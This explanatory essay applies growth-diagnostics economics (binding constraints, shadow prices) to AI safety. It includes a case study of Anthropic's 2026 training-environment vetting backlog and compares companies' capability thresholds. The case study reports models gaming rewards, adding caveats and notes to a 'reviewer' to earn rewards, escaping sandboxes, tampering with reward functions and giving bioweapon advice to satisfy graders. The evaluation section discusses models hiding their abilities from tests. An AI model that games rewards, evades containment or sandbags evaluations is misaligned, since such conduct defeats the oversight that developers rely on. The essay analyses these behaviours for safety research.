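# How to tell which constraint on AI safety currently binds

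## What it means for one constraint on AI safety to bind

AI safety is the effort to develop and use artificial intelligence without losing control of it or enabling serious misuse. It depends on several conditions, including that developers know how to control the systems they build, that someone measures how dangerous those systems are, and that companies protect them from theft. At any one time, one of these conditions may limit the outcome more than the others. Economists call it the binding constraint, the one whose slight relaxation would improve the outcome most. A constraint's shadow price is how much the outcome would improve if that constraint were relaxed by one unit, so the binding constraint is the one with the highest shadow price.

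The idea has a history in development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2008) argued that the constraints on economic activity differ from setting to setting, and that reformers should set their priorities accordingly. For example, cheaper credit does little for a country where firms see nothing worth investing in. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, but economists can observe growth every year in many countries, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of whether humanity keeps control of advanced AI. Estimates of how conditions affect that outcome therefore have to come from a model.

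### Weakest links and products

Suppose a safe outcome needs four conditions, each scored from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to hold. The scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the lowest score, which here is 0.3. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, applied this rule to public goods, as when each member of a community is responsible for one link of a chain. Raising the 0.9 to 1 changes nothing. Raising the 0.3 raises the result by the same amount until that condition reaches 0.5. Beyond that point, the condition that started at 0.5 is the lowest and becomes the binding constraint.

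Under the product rule, the scores multiply. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this rule and took the name from the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model a product requires several tasks. A worker's skill is the expected share of the product's full value that survives that worker's performance, mistakes by different workers are independent, and expected output is proportional to all the skills multiplied together. For the four conditions, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108. Adding 0.1 to one condition at a time gives these results:

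| Condition improved by 0.1 | Weakest-link result (from 0.3) | Product result (from 0.108) | Shadow price in the product model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1215 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1296 | 0.216 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.36 |

Both rules pick out the same binding constraint, but they differ on the value of improving the other conditions. In the product model, a condition's shadow price is the product of all the other scores, so work on the stronger conditions always brings some return. The model also implies, as Kremer showed, that improving one task is worth more when the others go well. If the weakest condition improves from 0.3 to 0.5, the shadow price of the condition already at 0.5 rises from 0.216 to 0.36. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, found the same pattern in the workplace, where automating some tasks raises the value of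 the bottleneck tasks that remain. They warn against indices that combine tasks linearly. An average would mislead here too, because the four scores average 0.625, far above the result under either rule.

Some cases fall between the weakest-link rule and the product rule. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy with a formula that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero the formula becomes the weakest-link rule, and at one it becomes a form of the product rule. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity below one, so even infinite output on every task but one leaves the total limited by the remaining task. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept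 improving at their historical rate on the tasks they already did. This is decent evidence for weak links in an economy, but AI safety has no comparable data, so the choice between the two rules remains a matter of judgment.

The product rule's assumption of independence is also doubtful for AI. A government that took the danger seriously would probably fund evaluation, demand better security and enforce restraint. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product and can be as high as the lowest score. If the scores are read as probabilities, the two rules therefore give the ends of a range, from 0.108 if the four conditions are independent to 0.3 if they move together as closely as possible.

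Backup protections help less when their failures are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines defense in depth, in which developers stack several imperfect protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Two protections that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if a single flaw defeats both.

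The Challenger accident was more complicated than the O-ring theory named after its failed seal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Diane Vaughan's 1996 investigation, which found that the seal's failure was one of many overlapping causes, including social, organizational and economic ones. Similarly, a low score on one condition can be a symptom of a problem that lowers several scores.

In the product model, the best condition to work on also depends on cost. Adding 0.1 to the weakest condition raises the result three times as much as adding 0.1 to the strongest (0.036 against 0.012), but if it costs five times as much, a funder does better to work on the strongest. Under a strict weakest-link rule, only improving the weakest condition changes the result, whatever the cost.

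### The five candidate constraints

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed account of the conditions for safe AI in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which names three "security factors". In his toy model, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range.

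*Safety progress* is the ability to build and deploy more capable AI without losing control of it or enabling serious misuse. It widens the safety range, for instance through research on shaping an AI's motivations or limiting what a rogue system could do. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous an AI system or development step is. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Capability restraint* is the ability of developers and governments to slow or stop capability gains when safety requires it, whether through one company's caution, limits on computing power, mutual promises or law.

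Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave where toxic slime releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that can melt the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows some of it, and capability restraint is the party's ability to stand still until the way is clear.

In this picture, safety progress and restraint can partly replace each other. A developer whose safety range extends far beyond its frontier needs little restraint, and a world that could stop at will could accept slower safety progress. Poor restraint therefore binds only when the frontier is close to the edge of the safety range or beyond it. Risk evaluation is harder to replace, because a developer that cannot locate the edge does not know when to stop. So the factor with the lowest score may not be the binding one, and identifying the binding one requires comparing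 how much a small improvement in each factor would help.

Carlsmith was writing about loss of control and counted "hardening" the outside world as a kind of safety progress. If a diagnosis also covers theft and misuse, two more conditions need separate treatment, because different people would have to work on them and different evidence would show that they weren't met.

One is *developer security*, the ability of an AI company to protect its model weights and to keep its own models inside their intended environments. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, access limits and protection of its weights. Even if a company has judged a model's risk correctly, held back its release and applied safeguards, someone who steals the weights can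 run the model without the filters or monitoring. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists information security among four minimum safeguards for the stage when AI agents do much of the work of AI development. Another is detecting internal agents that badly misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

The other is *societal resilience*, the outside world's ability to withstand capabilities that have spread beyond their developer's control. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. In his example, a bad actor uses an AI with superhuman software engineering skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Better alignment research at the developer would not strengthen the lab's defenses. The *International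 AI Safety Report* (2025) also includes controls outside the AI model in defense in depth, which it compares to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection.

A single score for any of the five constraints hides differences among developers. One company's caution does not cancel out a rival's recklessness, so restraint across the industry resembles a weakest-link good, limited by the least careful developer. A published safety technique is closer to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where the largest single contribution sets the benefit for everyone. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributors undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. This is only mildly reassuring about restraint, because a developer that does not believe in the danger has no reason to hold back.

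### Why the binding constraint moves

*Getting Out of the Rut*, an article on the World Bank's experience with growth diagnostics, advises governments to tackle the one or two most binding constraints "as they emerge over time". Sometimes the binding constraint changes simply because the weakest condition improves, as in the example where it passes 0.5. It can also change for reasons specific to AI.

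A condition can improve every year and still become the bottleneck, because more capable systems raise the standard that every condition has to meet. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

AI also supplies labor for safety work, but it may help some parts of that work more than others. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and one in which safe AI strengthens the security factors. If alignment research continues to depend on scarce human researchers while capabilities research does not, safety progress falls behind quickly. If AI can automate alignment research well, the shortage may appear elsewhere. In *On restraining AI development for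 the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith calls restraint an especially political problem whose first bottleneck is widespread political will, and suspects that AI labor will help less there. *The Checklist*, an essay that divides safety work by stages of AI development, argues that if adequate safeguards exist for the most powerful systems, that will probably be because AI accelerated safety research in the stage before.

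The value of time also changes. Carlsmith identifies a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but not yet able to disempower humanity. A pause at that point allows far more safety work than an earlier one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly claims that slowing down was pointless in 2023 but is useful now. The argument assumes that the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint in total. Carlsmith doubts this, because early efforts could build the institutions and habits that later ones need, and because people who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment give others reason to doubt them. The sweet spot may also differ between factors, since AI might become useful for negotiating agreements before it becomes useful for alignment research.

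### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Effort on the wrong condition achieves nothing in the weakest-link model, and in the product model's example it can achieve as little as a third of what it would have achieved on the right one. Misdirected effort can also use up goodwill. Hausmann and colleagues valued diagnosis partly because reformers have little political capital, and Carlsmith fears that badly judged attempts at restraint could provoke a backlash without improving safety.

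Some misdirected remedies do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that creates general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. The general-purpose company sets the initial levels of performance and safety, and the specialist then decides whether to refine them. In the model, weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while regulating both companies can avoid this. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real rules backfire, but it is a reason not to regulate a party just because it is the easiest to reach.

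A diagnosis can also help make itself true. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country does better to rush if its rival is rushing. But rushing when the rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so holding back can be the better choice for both. A government that wrongly assumes restraint is impossible will rush, giving its rival a reason to rush too.

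Relying too much on restraint is also risky, because delay prolongs exposure to other dangers. Carlsmith assumes a background risk of 0.75% a year that any given person dies, and of 0.1% a year that an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI occurs. On those figures, in an idealized world where a pause works as intended, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a pause could meet that threshold for years, though perhaps not for decades. This test compares the shadow price of further delay with the harm from waiting, and the result depends partly on how fast safety progresses during the pause.

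### Indicators, thresholds and triggers

Nobody can directly observe a score such as 0.3, so a diagnosis has to rest on tests of how a constraint behaves and on evidence that builds up over time. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that makes one diagnosis of the binding constraint more likely than another. A threshold is a stated level of a capability or other quantity at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A trigger is the observation that counts, under a commitment or rule, as reaching a threshold. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a trigger occurs, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues.

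A company might promise that if a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon in a controlled test, it will not release the model until stronger misuse filters are working. Some commitments may call for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI capabilities growth so that safety work can keep up. Carlsmith favors a similar structure for restraint in general, with standards that apply again at each new level of development and that developers can realistically meet.

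A leading indicator changes before harm occurs. Examples include a rising score on a test of hacking ability and a shrinking open-weight lag (the time between a closed model reaching a capability and a downloadable model matching it). A lagging indicator, such as the damage from AI-assisted break-ins, changes only afterwards. Lagging indicators are harder to dispute, but a commitment triggered by one takes effect after the damage is done. Leading indicators leave time to act, but they require inferring from a test result a danger that may never occur.

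## Four tests for whether a constraint binds

Economists who advise governments also have to infer how much a country's growth would gain from changes such as better schools or cheaper credit. They look at prices, past changes and the behavior of firms. Their method, growth diagnostics, began with a puzzle that Hausmann and colleagues described in a 2005 working paper. Brazil and El Salvador carried out major reforms in the 1990s and then grew slowly, while the Dominican Republic made modest reforms and grew very fast for more than a decade. The paper's explanation was that Brazil and El Salvador had removed some obstacles to growth but not necessarily the binding one.

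The method works down a tree of questions. If a country invests too little, an analyst asks whether investments there would earn little, investors cannot keep what they earn, or finance costs too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions, and the analyst discards branches along the way. In El Salvador, Hausmann and colleagues dismissed high taxes because the marginal income tax rate was only 25% and the value added tax 13%. They dismissed economic instability because the country had low inflation, a moderate deficit and a good credit rating. For AI safety, the five candidate constraints could form the top branches of a similar tree. Under developer security, for example, the next question would be whether the company is weaker at stopping thieves or at containing its own models.

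### The shadow price as a derivative

Let *b* be the available amount of a scarce resource, *x* a plan, *f*(*x*) the outcome of that plan and *g*(*x*) the amount of the resource it uses. The best attainable outcome is

*V*(*b*) = the maximum of *f*(*x*) over all plans with *g*(*x*) ≤ *b*,

and the shadow price is the derivative λ = d*V*/d*b*. Because *V* is the best attainable outcome, the definition assumes that people revise their plans when they get more of the resource. If the best plan leaves some of the resource unused, the shadow price is zero.

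Suppose a company has 50 hours of expert time a week to divide between two kinds of safety test, and *x* hours on either kind uncover 2√*x* serious flaws. The best plan is an even split, which uncovers *V*(*b*) = 4√(*b*/2) flaws with *b* hours a week, or 20 flaws with 50 hours. The shadow price of an hour is √(2/*b*), so another hour would uncover about 0.2 more flaws. With 200 hours the company would find 40 flaws a week, and another hour would add only 0.1. If it also has more computers than the tests can use, the shadow price of a computer is zero, even if its rivals own far more.

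Hausmann and colleagues applied the same idea to distortions, which are gaps between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. A tax on investment creates one such gap. If *u* is welfare, τ<sub>j</sub> is the size of distortion *j*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>i</sub> are the marginal values of activity *i* to society and to private actors, then

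d*u*/dτ<sub>j</sub> = −λ<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> ∂(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>)/∂τ<sub>j</sub>.

The term −λ<sub>j</sub> is the direct effect, so a small cut in the distortion raises welfare by λ<sub>j</sub> per unit. The sum is the knock-on effects on every other distorted activity, which can be good or bad. In one of their examples, a country has tariffs on both a finished product and a part that goes into it. Cutting the tariff on the part makes the finished product cheaper to produce, but the country was already making too much of the finished product because of the tariff on it. If that tariff's distortion is severe enough, the cut leaves the country worse off.

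Similar reversals are possible in AI safety. Better misuse filters might persuade a company to build and offer a more capable model, and thieves who stole its weights could then do more harm. In that case, safety progress would increase the harm that weak developer security could cause.

Since nobody can list every distortion or predict every interaction, Hausmann and colleagues recommend acting on the constraint with the largest direct effect, because a larger gain is more likely to outweigh any losses elsewhere. That constraint may not be the largest distortion. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country, which could be abolished with hardly any effect on growth.

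### Price, movement, bypass and dependence

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) turned the theory into practical advice in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, which they called a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about a diagnosis rather than prescribing steps. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists the mindbook's four signs that a constraint is likely to bind: its shadow price is high, changes in it produce significant changes in the objective, people are trying to bypass it, and those who rely on it less are more likely to thrive.

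The price test starts from the idea that people pay a lot for what they badly lack. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and had workers with few years of schooling, so comparing quantities would suggest the same remedies for both, but their prices were very different. In the late 1990s Brazil's real overnight interest rate exceeded 30%, and the country had already run up foreign debts worth 460% of its exports. El Salvador had the lowest real lending rate of 16 Latin American countries in 2001, and its banks held more money than domestic borrowers wanted. Returns to schooling were among the region's highest in Brazil and below average in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that scarce savings limited growth in Brazil and that El Salvador lacked productive investments.

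A small number of security engineers at AI companies is weak evidence that developer security binds. Better evidence would be unusually high pay for these engineers, or a company giving up valuable work to get more of their time. But *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) points out that market prices become uninformative when a government caps interest rates or banks ration credit, and many inputs to safety have no price at all. Nobody inside a company bids for an hour of a reviewer's time, for example, so a shortage of reviewers shows up as a queue.

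The movement test is whether the outcome changes when the constraint does. When emigrants sent much more money home to El Salvador, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely changed, which is evidence against a lack of savings being the constraint. Brazil's growth, by contrast, rose and fell with the availability of foreign finance. Rodrik adds that "a constant cannot explain a change", so a weakness present in both good and bad years cannot account for the difference between them.

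In AI safety, the test could use any large change in one condition, such as a company doubling its evaluation staff. If risk evaluation was the binding constraint, the company should then find more dangerous behaviors before release, and fewer should surface afterwards. The drop after release matters because more evaluators will usually find more problems even if the product gets no safer. If neither number changed, another constraint was probably binding.

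The bypass test looks for attempts to work around a constraint, since firms often try to do without what they cannot get. Rodrik's examples include businesses that finance themselves internally and businesses that enforce contracts on their own. Likewise, an AI company short of human evaluators may use AI models to grade other models. In AI safety, the test works only if those bypassing the constraint want the safe outcome. A company that smuggles computer chips past an export control is trying to get more capability, so its smuggling is evidence that the control limits capability, but not that a shortage of chips limits safety.

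Santos and Hani call the dependence test "Camels and Hippos". A desert with many camels and no hippos is probably short of water. In an economy that is short of skills, industries that need many skilled workers should contribute less to exports, output or employment than those that need few. For AI safety, the most useful comparison is between kinds of safety work. If expert judgment is scarce, research whose results a computer can check should advance faster than research that experts have to assess. If computing power is scarce, theoretical work and experiments on small models should do relatively well. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret, because a company with no safety team may prosper only because it avoided the expense.

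Santos and Hani also stress that a factor binds only if it is scarcer than the factors it works with, so an analyst has to examine those too. Their example of Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, shows how an obvious shortage can mislead. In 2010 the average worker there had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. But workers in Chiapas also earned 35.8% less than people elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. Adjusting for the quality of schools still left a large gap, so more or better schooling alone would not have closed it. Weak demand for skills can also cause low schooling by giving people less reason to study.

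The four signs are evidence that a constraint binds, but not proof. According to Lippolis, the mindbook uses them in a Bayesian argument, which starts with a prior probability that the constraint binds and revises it according to how often a binding constraint produces each sign. In practice, analysts rarely calculate the probabilities.

### Anthropic's vetting backlog in spring 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides an unusually detailed case. It trains Claude partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial settings called environments and receives rewards for success. Some environments are flawed because a model can earn the reward by cheating, or cannot earn it any other way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, identifies these flaws as a disproportionately large source of misaligned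 behavior. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on one model, Mythos Preview, after noticing signs of cheating. The model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It had automated the review of all environments, but a person had to judge each flagged one, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and the review process, and asked each environment's owners to test and repair it. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and it reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

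An invented example shows why faster production could not help. Suppose monitors flag 100 environments a week and people can judge 60, so the backlog grows by 40 a week. If faster production raises the flags to 120 a week, people still judge 60 and the backlog grows by 60 a week instead. If people could judge 61, one more environment would get through review each week. The number judged is the smaller of flags and review capacity, so at 100 flags a week the shadow price of review capacity is 1 until capacity reaches 100 and 0 beyond that. The shadow price of production is 0 for as long as people cannot keep up.

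In this example, a four-week freeze on new environments would clear 240 of the 400 waiting. When production resumed, the backlog would again grow by 40 a week unless the company had used the time to hire reviewers or improve the monitors. If fewer false alarms cut the flags to 50 a week, the backlog would shrink by 10 a week without any new reviewers. Anthropic's decision to rebuild its review process during the freeze was therefore at least as important as the freeze.

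Most of the facts that Anthropic reported bear on one of the four tests:

| What happened | Test | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged environments needed human judgment, and problems outpaced the staff | Price | Review was scarce, with a backlog in place of a price |
| Anthropic gave up about a month of changes to its environments | Price | The company valued better vetting more than faster production |
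| It flagged over 10% of environments during the freeze and had them fixed | Movement | More time for vetting improved the training mix |
| It had automated much of the review | Bypass | The company was trying to rely less on human reviewers |
| Production sped up while vetting fell behind | Dependence | Work that needed less human judgment was growing faster |
| It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Price | Developer security was scarce as well |

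The evidence on price is the strongest, because Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for a month, which a company with commercial rivals does not do lightly. The evidence on movement is harder to interpret, because Anthropic halted changes, rebuilt its software and tightened its review all at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them. That evidence also concerns the number of flawed environments, which is only indirectly related to the safety of the finished model.

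An experiment by Anthropic fills part of that gap. The company trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehavior. But the experiment used only environments with known weaknesses, so it cannot show how much harm the smaller share of such environments in the normal training mix was doing.

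Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It did not attribute these mistakes to overwork. Reviewers may have been trying to cope with the backlog, or the criteria for dismissing a flag may have been too loose, and the company has since been tightening them. Either way, the mistakes are a reason not to rely on queue length alone. In the invented example, if reviewers dismissed 40 flags a week without reading them, the backlog would stay stable while flawed environments got through.

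The case offers little evidence about dependence, because production and vetting are different activities that could grow at different rates for many reasons. A better test would compare environments where a program can score the model's work with environments that need a person's judgment. If human judgment was the bottleneck, the backlog should have been concentrated in the second group.

Anthropic reassigned the 150 engineers as part of a separate security drive, not to clear the vetting backlog. The drive began in early April, when the company concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria help with diagnosis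 because they make a company decide in advance what would show that a shortage had eased. But they cover only what their writers thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that the security work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and it paused some of its testing and training after incidents in such tests came to light in July.

So in April 2026 Anthropic showed signs of scarcity in both risk evaluation and developer security. Vetting environments is a form of risk evaluation because it measures how dangerous a step in development is, and the freeze was a small act of capability restraint that gave the vetting time to catch up. The freeze delayed Anthropic's training environments, while the reassignment, which was about developer security, delayed its products. Without a common measure of those delays and the resulting gains in safety, nobody can tell which shortage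 had the higher shadow price.

### Criticisms of the method

Constraints interact, and critics doubt that growth diagnostics can handle this. According to Lippolis, Aghion and Durlauf object in *From Growth Theory to Policy Design* that the method cannot deal with a country that lacks both the supply of a factor and demand for it. Outside testing of AI models could face the same difficulty. Companies may not commission demanding tests because few people can run them, and few people may learn to run them because companies do not commission them. Lippolis also cites Rodriguez, who asked why a government must remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. In their own country reports, the method's founders often recommend acting on several constraints.

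In *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, Dixit (2007) proposed a Bayesian procedure for identifying the causes of one country's failure. It would use research on how often each cause produces each symptom, and could weigh many causes together. Lippolis reports that Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner conceded this would be better in theory but kept the tree because people find it easier to understand. Rodrik's reply to the broader complaint is that a country with many problems still has to decide what to do first. A company that cannot rank two shortages can reasonably work on both, as Anthropic did.

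A related weakness is that the tests identify only the constraint that binds now. The Dominican Republic grew fast despite weak institutions until a banking crisis in 2002, and Hausmann and colleagues inferred that the shadow price of better institutions had risen as the economy grew. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraint will bind later. This is a bigger problem for AI safety than for growth, because a country can recover from a banking crisis and revise its diagnosis, but if the next constraint to bind is the ability to control a much more capable model, we may be unable to correct the mistake.

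Missing prices are also a more serious problem in AI safety. They cause trouble even in economics, where Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report from more than a decade of practice that a shortage of finance is often hard to disprove. Economists can estimate some missing prices statistically. To find the value of schooling, for example, they fit the equation

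log(income) = α + β<sub>1</sub> × years of schooling + β<sub>2</sub> × years of experience + error

to data on many workers. The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> is roughly the proportional gain in pay from another year at school, and Santos and Hani put the usual average at between 5% and 8%.

No comparable data exist for AI safety, which has few companies and even fewer published figures. Even perfect data on pay would measure the wrong thing, because salaries reflect what safety staff are worth to their employers, and most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone else. Hausmann and colleagues call this kind of gap between private and social value a distortion. It makes high prices more informative than low ones. A company giving up a lot to improve its security is good evidence of scarcity, but when companies pay little for some kind of safety work, it may be plentiful, or it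 may be badly needed and nobody has a commercial reason to buy it.

Critics also often complain that a skilled analyst can explain anything afterwards. Lippolis notes that the evidence may include surveys, election results and even anecdotes, provided they form a coherent causal story, which leaves plenty of room for stories built to fit the facts. Analysts can also settle on an answer too early because of their assumptions. Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against applying the method indiscriminately. According to Lippolis, they fault it for assuming that more investment is always the key to growth, when a country might gain more by using its existing investment better. Someone studying a review backlog could similarly assume that the answer is more reviewers and overlook the false alarms.

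Rodrik accepts that nobody can be sure they have found the right constraint. He argues that the method still improves the debate, because anyone who recommends a remedy has to say which constraint they think binds and give evidence for it. The mindbook also tells analysts to work out what else would be true if their explanation were right, check whether it is, and start again if it isn't. For economic growth, this deals with the uncertainty fairly well, since new figures will probably show when an explanation is wrong.

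That answer is much weaker for AI safety, where this criticism is more damaging than the others. A year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with safeguards working and with models not yet being capable enough for the safeguards' failures to matter, so people can keep holding either view until it is too late to find out who was right.

The best remedy is to use outcomes that occur often, such as defects in training environments, and to write down predictions before the results come in. Anthropic's backlog shows why the predictions are needed, since the company's account of it supports more than one explanation. The cause may have been a shortage of human judgment, but the company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide it, and it traced that error and other problems to misconfigurations and messy code. If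 bad code was the bottleneck, hiring reviewers would have achieved little, and the rebuilt software should have solved most of the problem. If judgment was the bottleneck, the backlog should return the next time production outpaces the reviewers. A company could find out by recording its prediction, giving extra reviewers to only some teams, and counting the flawed environments that later turn up in each team's training runs.

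## Reading capability evaluations against thresholds

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. Companies repeat these tests on each major model and publish many of their thresholds in advance, so a result can contradict an earlier prediction, which little other evidence about AI safety can do. Evaluations can also give early warning of risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

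### From a feared outcome to a test result

An evaluator starts from a harmful outcome, such as a biological attack by people with only basic scientific training, and identifies the capability a model would need to make it possible. In this case, the model would need to help such people do work they couldn't otherwise do. Testing this directly would mean helping someone build a weapon, so the evaluator designs a proxy, a safer task that draws on similar skills. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

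The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. This can mean giving the model software tools, letting it reason before it answers, or keeping the best of several attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic elicitation techniques, although it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

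The last step is to compare the evaluation results with the threshold. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, so this step takes judgment, though xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores.

A proxy test can rule out a capability if any model able to do the real task would almost certainly pass it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses, even with good elicitation, is very unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But a model that answers them perfectly may still be little help in a real attack, which also requires materials and practical skill.

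Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass the proxy test 95% of the time. A model without it would pass half the time, because the test is easier than the real task. By Bayes' rule, failing the test cuts the probability of danger to 0.01/0.41, or about 2%, while passing raises it only to 0.19/0.59, or 32%. The same calculation shows how a test can lose its value:

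| Situation | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proxy, good elicitation | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Poor elicitation, or a model that hides its ability | 60% | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

If elicitation is poor or the model hides its ability, a failed test offers little reassurance that the model lacks the capability. A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them, and another high score then gives the evaluator no new information. To show that a capability is real, evaluators need something closer to the actual task, such as a controlled trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. These trials take much longer than a set of questions, so companies have usually relied on ruling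 capabilities out.

Telling whether a model has crossed a threshold has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out increasingly depended on subjective assessments. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, because the precaution no longer depends on judging correctly whether the model crossed the threshold.

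### What three companies count as dangerous

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 8, 2026. The table compares its thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as they stood in December 2025.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For novel weapons, replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need | High: meaningfully helping novices to create known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a threat without human intervention | Helping actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
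| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: doing comparable work against many hardened critical systems without human intervention | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Accelerating AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI at comparable cost |

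The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ between companies. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, and during development of a model at the Critical level, even if it does not plan to deploy it. Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards separately from stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to adopt the stronger ones if other companies do not. Earlier versions of its policy included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* discusses.

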